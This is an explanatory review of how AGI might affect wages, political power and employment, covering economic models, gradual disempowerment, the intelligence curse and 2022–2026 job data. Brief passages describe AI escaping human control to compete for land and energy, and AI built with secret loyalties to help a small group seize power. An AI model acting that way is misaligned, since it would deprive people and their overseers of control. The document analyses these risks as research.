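If AI made food and housing cheap enough, people could live well on a small wage. But horses lost their jobs even though their feed became cheaper as tractors spread, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930. The discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that their stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way.

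People may face a similar difficulty with any resource that AI also uses and can't easily make more of. Suppose a person earns $20 a day, and the land and energy for their food and home cost $10. If the owner of a data centre can earn more from the same land and energy, their price might rise to $25. The worker's wage still buys as much software or entertainment as before, but no longer enough food. Benzell raises this objection to the idea of a zone without AI, because people could go back to their old way of life only if the AGI economy left them the resources for it.

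Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Part of that income would be higher rent, which landowners would receive and tenants would pay.

Scarcity also helps explain why wages collapse in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's. Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, as might happen if the economy were running short of land or materials. Adding machines therefore makes each worker, human or machine, less productive. Restrepo assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, so the millionth machine is as productive as the first. Thompson and colleagues consider this one of his strongest assumptions, and mention that rare earth minerals could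 limit growth however much compute there is.

### Services that people want from other people

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, which is interesting partly because people struggle at it. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son give five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, a role an AI system can't fill however good it is.

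Restrepo doubts that this protects as many jobs as people think. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from the best medical AI because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough extra compute can always make up for an AI not being human, so there is a limit to what a human therapist or nurse can charge. Hanson considers the case with no such limit. If people keep spending a fixed fraction of their income on services from humans, wages grow with the economy. In his example, where human work keeps a fifth of its former weight in production, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise by roughly 30% a year.

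This disagreement is about how much rich people will spend on human company, skill and attention. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, total wages would be 17% lower than today in an economy ten times as large, and 67% higher in one twenty times as large. Benzell thinks the labour share will probably fall to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI, but he sees about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher than today. His estimate barely changed after he read Restrepo's paper.

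An economy that pays people for being admired could have high average wages even if many people had no audience and earned little. Most of the money spent on sport, for example, goes to a few famous athletes.

### Tasks that resist automation

Workers would be in a much stronger position if AI could do nearly everything than if it could do everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth can depend on the essential things that are hardest to improve. Suppose a firm's staff spend 90% of their time on tasks that AI learns to do instantly and for free. If they move all their time to the other 10%, the firm can produce ten times as much, but no more than that until somebody finds a way to speed up the remaining tasks. The firm spends almost nothing on the automated tasks, and most of the money goes to the people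 who do the rest.

This happens to the ten workers, who earn a full basket when AI can farm but not supply power. Aghion and colleagues can therefore expect people to keep a large share of income even when machines do most of the work. Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes that every essential task eventually becomes automatable. Which conclusion holds depends on whether AI can do the last few essential tasks, and it is hard to learn much about that from tests of what AI can do today.

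Resistance to automation can matter even if it is temporary. Thompson and colleagues suspect that some tasks will need so much compute that people remain cheaper for a long time. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still be cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that computer processors are improving more slowly than they used to, with annual gains in performance per dollar falling from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. However, the chips used for AI kept improving for longer, and better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown.

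One of their examples is already out of date. They argued that large increases in compute might bring only small gains, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which the best AI system had scored 16% and people averaged 62%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a newer test in the series. This is a reason to be careful about predicting which tasks will stay hard for AI, though it doesn't refute their general point about cost.

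Thompson and colleagues also argue that AI may not need to do everything for the economy to outgrow human labour, as long as it does enough for output to keep rising. For example, an economy could grow indefinitely without robot athletes, and human athletes could keep their jobs without becoming essential to anyone else's standard of living.

### Who would buy the output?

A firm's own employees buy only a tiny part of what it makes, so dismissing them cuts its costs by far more than its sales. The common objection that firms can't replace all their workers, because nobody would be left to buy what they sell, is therefore a weak reason for any one firm to hold back.

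Across the whole economy, the money firms stop paying in wages goes to someone else. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, and wages fall from $60 to $10. The owners then receive $90 instead of $40, so they can buy everything the workers no longer can. They may want different things, such as larger houses or more data centres, and firms would make those instead. In Ricardo's £20,000 example from 1821, the capitalist was just as content with a smaller output as long as his profit was safe.

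The objection is stronger in the short run. If the owners tried to save the extra $50 and nobody wanted to invest it, firms would be left with unsold goods and might cut production. This is close to the crash that Norbert Wiener expected. Most long-run models rule it out by assuming that people spend or invest everything they earn. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and still finds that automation increases growth but also inequality. In its main model, real wages fall at first and can take generations to recover.

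*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) gives a Marxist argument that full automation would undermine itself. In Song's model, only human labour creates new value, and profit is the part of that value that workers don't receive. If firms replace nearly everyone, both value and profit tend to zero. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that only human labour creates value. An owner whose machines produced houses and food without workers would still have plenty to consume or sell, even if none of it counted as new value in the model.

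A lack of customers is therefore more likely to cause recessions on the way to full automation than to prevent it. Owners who would lose money in those recessions could also have a reason to support income payments like those Leontief proposed.

### Obedient machines

All these models assume that AI does what its owners want. In Yango's model, firms rent AI as they rent other equipment. Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human guidance. Hanson allows for independent machines, but they reliably repay the investors who paid to create them.

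If people had to supervise AI, the results could change completely. Suppose a person in the basket economy must spend a day checking each basket before it is safe to use, because nobody trusts AI to do it. Ten people can then approve only ten baskets a day, however much compute there is. Checking becomes a task that is hard to automate, and the ten workers could once again earn a full basket each. Every improvement that let AI work safely with less supervision would increase output but weaken the workers' position.

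If people completely lost control of the machines, the owners would be affected too. Machines that could keep their output would need neither owners nor workers, and would compete with both for land and energy.

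## What people lose if their work is not needed: the debate since 2024

An economy with AGI could probably afford to pay everyone an income, but nothing in the economic models implies that the people who control its output would have to share it. Since late 2024, several researchers have argued that whether they would share it is a more serious problem than whether there would be enough. Ordinary people have influence partly because states and firms need their work, so if that work is no longer needed, they might also lose the power to demand a share of the output. A later government can correct a loss of income, but the loss could become permanent if governments no longer have to listen to most people.

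This is why some researchers count the loss of work as a catastrophic risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and the lasting destruction of humanity's prospects. They think this loss could lead to extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy and might lose them to more profitable uses. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, personally guesses that there is a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. History offers some evidence about the steps that would lead to this outcome.

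### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts with the reasons powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People produce profits and tax revenue, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxes benefits from good schools and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive. Similarly, Silicon Valley companies did their programmers' laundry because a programmer with a better offer could leave.

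Their argument has four steps:

1. States and firms invest in people largely because they need people's work.
2. A state that gets its money elsewhere, for example from oil, has less reason to invest in its citizens, and often doesn't.
3. AGI would give states and firms an income that requires nobody's work.
4. They would therefore stop investing in people, who would have no work to withhold in protest.

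Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from a resource a rentier state. They call the harm this income can do the resource curse. (The "rent" here is the resource income, not the extra pay that some workers earn.) Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI might do that work too. An oil state also has to prepare for the day its oil runs out, whereas AI doesn't run out.

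They argue that a state has less reason to pay for schools if it gains nothing from educated citizens, even if parents want human teachers. This is their answer to people who expect that preference to preserve jobs such as teaching.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise:

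> maximum revenue / national income = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a government can collect up to 46% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but only 4.9% when it is 5%. Governments in rich countries collect about a third of national income in taxes of all kinds, so if labour's share fell to 5%, they would have to tax something else.

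### Why capital might matter more

In a December 2024 essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine argued that money will matter more once AI makes everything cheap, not less, as many people assume. Rich people and companies often struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and sometimes more interested in their work than in an offer. A mathematician who loves elegant proofs may refuse to spend her life checking dull software, but an AI mathematician would do it, and anyone who could pay for the compute could run a thousand copies.

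People without capital would lose their ways of getting ahead. Investors now have to find and persuade good founders, but they might instead have AI run hundreds of start-ups. Scientists and thinkers could no longer stand out if AI produced better discoveries and ideas in bulk. Laine thinks politics might be safer, because most people probably want human politicians. His best case is a richer, more unequal and almost static Norway, where everyone lives well but a family's position depends on what it owned when AGI arrived.

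He doubts that governments would redistribute the wealth. The historian Walter Scheidel has argued that large falls in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from peaceful political choice. But people could live decently without anything close to equality. Many governments already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and they didn't need an upheaval of that kind to start. Scheidel's history is better evidence that the owners would stay far richer than that everyone else would starve.

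### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people have influenced society more through being needed by economies, cultures and governments than through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The table shows how Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence on people. The resulting loss of influence could be relative, where people may live better than today but have less and less say, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs or lose their basic freedoms.

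| | Why it needs people now | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work, and consumers account for about 70% of US spending | People get richer while AI makes more of the decisions and a growing share of output serves AI operations | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruined their believers tended to die out | Human art flourishes on the margins, like many Indigenous cultures in North America | AI spreads ideas that harm people or that they can't understand |
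| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Elections continue, but AI writes and applies most of the law | The state treats people as a nuisance and can stop any protest before it starts |

Suppose a household's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The household can buy twice as much as before, but its share of total spending has fallen by 98%, and businesses have that much less reason to care what it wants.

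Competition drives these changes even if nobody wants the result. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. Changes in one area can also spread to the others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could lobby and advertise in the same way.

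Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, people replaced by AI would lose their wages, governments would lose their taxes on work, and strikes would lose their force. Obedience would speed up these losses, since owners have more reason to replace people with AI they can rely on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its goals. For example, a thousand obedient systems, each told to maximise one company's profit, could together produce a world that none of their owners would have chosen.

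It is harder to see how obedient AI would leave every human powerless. Even an economy full of computing that benefits nobody would have owners, who could tell their AI to do something else. They would be unable to change course only if each feared losing to rivals by stopping first, and obedient AI might help them negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept it. Most people could therefore lose their influence even if every AI obeyed, but the owners would lose theirs only if their AI stopped obeying or they failed to cooperate with each other.

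### Seizing power without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that obedient AI could also help a few people take power on purpose. A leader who wants to overthrow a government, or stay in office after losing an election, currently needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle if it obeyed whoever gave the orders.

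Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI developer could secretly make AI loyal to themselves, and the government could later adopt it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for its own use and gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, hacking or weapons design. None of these requires AI that can do every job, so a country's army and police could stop needing people while most of its population was still employed.

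They recommend that developers build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. The AI's refusals would replace those of soldiers, and would rarely interfere with ordinary employers' use of it. But this protection would fail if the people who decide what the AI refuses were the ones plotting to seize power. Taking power this way would also be risky, because a ruler who had replaced his army and officials with AI would have few people left to tell him whether it was really obeying.

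### How good is the evidence from oil?

The intelligence curse argument relies heavily on the resource curse, only parts of which are well supported. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, increases some kinds of corruption and contributes to violent conflict in poorer countries. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, adds that researchers disagree considerably about the mechanisms. Drago and Laine's argument depends on one mechanism, that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. But autocrats could also use oil money to stay in power by paying for police or buying off rivals.

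Countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, so Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. It found no tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies kept most oil profits until governments in developing countries took control of them in the 1970s, and that the effect on politics appears only after that. If they are right, AI profits that stay with private developers would affect governments differently from AI profits that go to the state.

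Cause and effect could also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources, because few other industries can grow there. This might explain Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is very poor despite having minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. Those minerals are still in the ground, so they can't have freed the government from needing its people.

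Wiens, Poast and Clark studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on natural resources makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no clear effect on whether democracies survive. If AI has the same effect, people in dictatorships have more to fear from it than people in established democracies.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. (Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The political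 scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a state with AI surveillance and armed drones would have little reason to fear a revolt.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway has invested its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best-off in the world. Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway escape the resource curse, but doubt that many other countries could copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and effective courts when it found oil.

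Botswana, like Norway, has spent its resource income well, even though it started out poor. It was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit a year later. The government spent much of the income on roads, schools and clinics, and the economy was among the fastest-growing in the world for the next three decades. Botswana has held regular elections since independence, and the same party won all of them until 2024, when it lost heavily and handed over power peacefully. But inequality and unemployment are both very high, partly because diamond mining employs few people. Even when a government spends resource income well, the income doesn't necessarily reach people without jobs.

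Both countries had elections and reasonably honest institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that governments should prepare for AGI before it exists. But both countries still needed their people. Norway, for example, still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it could do without nearly all of its citizens' work.

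### Do political rights depend on being useful?

Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive to their people because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If people gained their rights for that reason, they might lose those rights once states no longer need them.

Being useful has never been enough to secure political rights. Enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton that made up about half of US exports, but they could not vote. Women also did essential work for centuries without the vote. Being able to stop working helped more. In 1893 a general strike pushed Belgium's parliament into giving all adult men the vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. AI would take the power to strike away from workers long before it could do every job.

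Retired people keep their rights even though they no longer work. But they share their elections and courts with people who do, and a government that abolished elections would face strikes from those workers. If no voter had anything to withhold, only the law and their rulers' habits would protect them. Those protections can last a long time, but they are easier to break when nobody can punish whoever breaks them.

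The closest existing examples of societies that don't need their citizens' work may be Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where citizens are only about a tenth of the population and foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work. The citizens are rich and well looked after but have little say in government. The foreigners have even less say, although the economy depends on them, since most can stay only while they have a job. So people can live comfortably without being needed if their rulers choose to share the wealth, though supporting a small minority costs much less than supporting everyone.

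### Would owning capital protect people?

Owning some of the machines is the obvious protection for people whose jobs machines take over, but most people don't own much. The poorer half of US households have only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth.

Even people who own a lot of capital might not keep their position. Laine expects them to have a permanent advantage, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that old fortunes can shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. English landowners were powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If someone's savings earn 10% a year while the economy grows by 30% a year, after ten years they have 2.6 times as much money, but the economy is nearly 14 times as large, so their share has fallen by about 81%. They would become poorer in absolute terms only if the prices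 of the things they needed rose faster than their savings.

Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2018 that people who could no longer compete with AI might be too weak to defend their property rights. Owning capital protects people less from powerlessness than from poverty, because a million small shareholders who can't strike or rebel are easier to expropriate than a few rich people with their own AI.

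### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. If a customer spends $1 on tokens and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, wherever the data centre is. Greece or Argentina could therefore benefit even if all the developers were in the US and China. The company that supplies the compute would count the tokens. If it couldn't verify them from outside the model, the government could charge a standard amount for that type of model or, as a last resort, demand access to the model's inner workings.

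The tax would replace some of the revenue that governments now get from taxing work, so they could keep paying for schools and benefits. At present it would raise little. A 10% tax on all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, at their current rate of about $135 billion a year, would bring in $13.5 billion worldwide. The US government alone collects more than $4 trillion a year in income and payroll taxes.

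The design would also leave out much of the AI that replaces workers. Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, because taxes on what businesses buy from each other can distort production. Someone who chatted with a model at home would pay the token tax, but a law firm that replaced its paralegals with AI agents running on the same model would not, so the tax would do little to discourage the firm. They prefer a token tax to a compute tax partly because more efficient models would reduce the revenue from a compute tax. But a token tax set as a percentage of the price has a similar weakness. If competition cuts the price of a thousand tokens from $1 to 50 cents, a 10% tax falls from 10 cents to 5.

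Companies could avoid the tax by running free models on their own computers, and the US has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Irwin and colleagues hope to deal with the first problem by monitoring advanced chips and with the second by having groups of countries act together.

A token tax would not make governments need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may make people even more dependent on the state, because a government that once relied on their taxes would provide their income and could threaten to withhold it. Irwin and colleagues share some of this concern, and want governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

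### Spreading ownership

Governments could instead give people a share of the capital, so that their income no longer depended on work. One way is a public fund like Norway's, which Irwin and colleagues mention as a possible supplement to the token tax. Another is the "universal basic compute" that Sam Altman suggested in 2024, in which everyone would receive a share of an AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so equal shares of compute could more than replace people's wages.

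A public fund would have to be enormous to support everyone. Norway limits its spending to about 3% of its fund a year over the long run, or roughly $9,000 per person. That is a useful supplement but not enough to live on in Norway, and no large country has saved nearly as much per person. A fund that owned a large part of the AI industry before its value rose could pay more, but taxpayers would lose money if the industry did worse than expected.

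Whether the state or individuals hold the shares also matters. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year. Income from personally owned shares would be harder for a governor to cut, but people can sell such shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control large companies. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also prevent people from using their shares in an emergency.

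### Building AI that needs people

Taxes and shared ownership are meant to protect people after AI has replaced them. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically necessary, by developing technologies that make them more productive before technologies that replace them. *The Intelligence Curse* gives a historical reason to think the choice of technology matters. Bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could carry bronze weapons, and power was concentrated in that elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, so rulers needed more people and power spread more widely.

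But ancient rulers adopted iron because it won battles, not to share power, and they would have gone back to small elites if those had won more. Similarly, AI that assists people will last only until AI alone does better. To preserve it after that, governments would have to ban or tax the cheaper system, and Kulveit and colleagues note that the more such a rule costs, the more reason everyone has to evade it. A country that kept the rule could also fall behind one that dropped it.

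Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), released on 13 July 2026, is the best-known call to steer AI in this direction. The four-sentence statement, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. It asks economists, governments and technology companies to build institutions that would make AI complement people. More than 200 people signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates and, according to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 2,000 had signed within two days.

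The long list of signatories shows that worry about AI's economic effects has become respectable among economists, but not that they agree on what to do, because the statement names no policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to how short and vague it is. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, described the pursuit of AGI as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work and wants to redirect it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who also signed, called for democratic choices in place of market forces, but his remarks printed in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) don't mention taxes or ownership.

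The economist John Cochrane ridiculed the idea that policymakers should act before they know what they are doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Korinek answers that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may allow only a few years. Workers' power may be another difference. When factories made nineteenth-century workers miserable, those workers could strike, and over time they won votes and better laws. Waiting is riskier if AI also takes away the means of correcting a mistake, although a government that intervened early because of a wrong forecast could lock in a bad policy.

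## Jobs and employers, 2022 to 2026

By autumn 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, there was still no sign of mass unemployment in the United States, which has some of the most detailed data. The Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* puts the unemployment rate at around 4.1%. But people in their early twenties have found it harder to get office jobs that AI can partly do, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

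### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many US employers. It followed a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Software development is highly exposed, for example, and construction is not.

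Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have grown by 10% too, so

> shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of job losses across the economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

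The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, not a fall in their total employment. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 did not. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. Some of the 47 may have taken a job in a shop because they couldn't find one in an office. Each of them widens the gap in two ways, by lowering the number in exposed jobs and by raising the number it is compared with. If the 98 workers were split in the original proportions, about 56 would have exposed jobs, and the actual 51 is 9% below that.

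Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught than knowledge that comes from experience, and that new graduates have mostly the first kind. Base pay hardly changed, though their data exclude bonuses and shares.

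They do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of this. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was only marginally significant. Something else may have been hurting educated workers. Or AI may be hurting them because it does what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

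The pandemic complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so nearly half of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a reversal, because they were lost after November 2022, when the earlier gain had already disappeared.

A third difficulty is that the gap is much smaller in a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The study is therefore good evidence that something changed at these firms, but less reliable evidence of the size of the change nationally.

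### What household surveys show

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, found a small version of it. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations slipped from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People that age make up about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone missing from those jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only

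> 0.9 points × 9% = about 0.1 points

They also traced this to fewer young people moving straight into exposed jobs from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate, rather than to layoffs.

Analyses of the whole workforce find even less effect on jobs. An update published on 14 October 2026 by Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 percentage points among those in the least exposed fifth.

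Atkinson and Yamco point out a weakness in such comparisons. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who has only waited tables counts as an unemployed waiter, even if AI is the reason nobody hired him as a programmer.

Comparing people by education avoids this problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* scores young graduates' occupations at 1.00 for AI exposure and those of young people without a degree at −0.61. If AI were causing the weak job market, unemployment should have risen more among graduates, but it rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years.

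Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, have the most recent figures. They studied June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They found no spike in unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

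The payroll data and the surveys could both be right, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a café is not unemployed. There is only slight evidence so far that graduates are making this kind of move. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen a little in three years but is lower than it was in 2017. The surveys are large enough to make a general collapse in graduate employment very unlikely, though not to rule out a modest effect on particular occupations.

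In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use the state's unemployment insurance claims to look for job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as suggestive evidence that college-educated Californians in exposed jobs are being laid off at higher rates.

### Was it remote work?

Firms began hiring relatively fewer junior workers in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute this to the spread of remote work, based on records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations that AI could affect are mostly those that people can do from home (rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77), so a study of AI alone may also pick up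 the effect of remote work.

When considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks, often until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

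Their explanation is that juniors need supervision and learn by being around other people, and both are harder remotely. Suppose a junior analyst costs $35 an hour and needs 15 minutes of supervision each hour from a senior colleague who costs $80 an hour. The total cost is $55 an hour. If remote supervision takes 24 minutes, the total rises to $67. An AI agent that cost $60 an hour, including supervision, would be more expensive than the junior in the office but cheaper than the one at home, so remote work could lead firms to use AI that they would otherwise reject.

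Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their estimate falls only from 18 points to 15 when they account for remote work. They also find the gap in jobs that people can't do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The results seem to differ because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which are easier to hand to a machine.

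Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025. Their early start date mainly weakens the claim that AI caused the whole decline. It provides little evidence about why the gap has widened since then, when AI systems were far better than in 2022.

### What employers report

Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs, but the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) is sceptical of these claims. Some firms are cutting jobs because they hired too many people during the pandemic, and others because they want to free up money to spend on AI. Human resources executives say AI's effect is clearer in jobs their firms have merged or decided not to fill. In a Census Bureau survey, about 20% of US firms said they use AI and only 5% reported any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses.

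Firms that adopt AI may be growing faster. SIEPR cites a study in which adopters increased employment by 10% in two years. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that sells workforce data, reports 27% more staff at firms that have adopted AI successfully. It also finds that demand for new employees in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 36% since November 2022, relative to the least exposed. Neither growth figure shows that AI creates jobs, because a firm with rising sales can afford both new software and new staff, and a firm that adopts AI successfully is likely to be well run in other ways.

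### Doubling the output of 802 programmers

AI has advanced furthest in programming, so programming gives an early view of what happens inside firms. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The chief technology officer measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before they become part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

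He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, compared with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using the tools, then kept rising as they gained experience. The company came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Working longer explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

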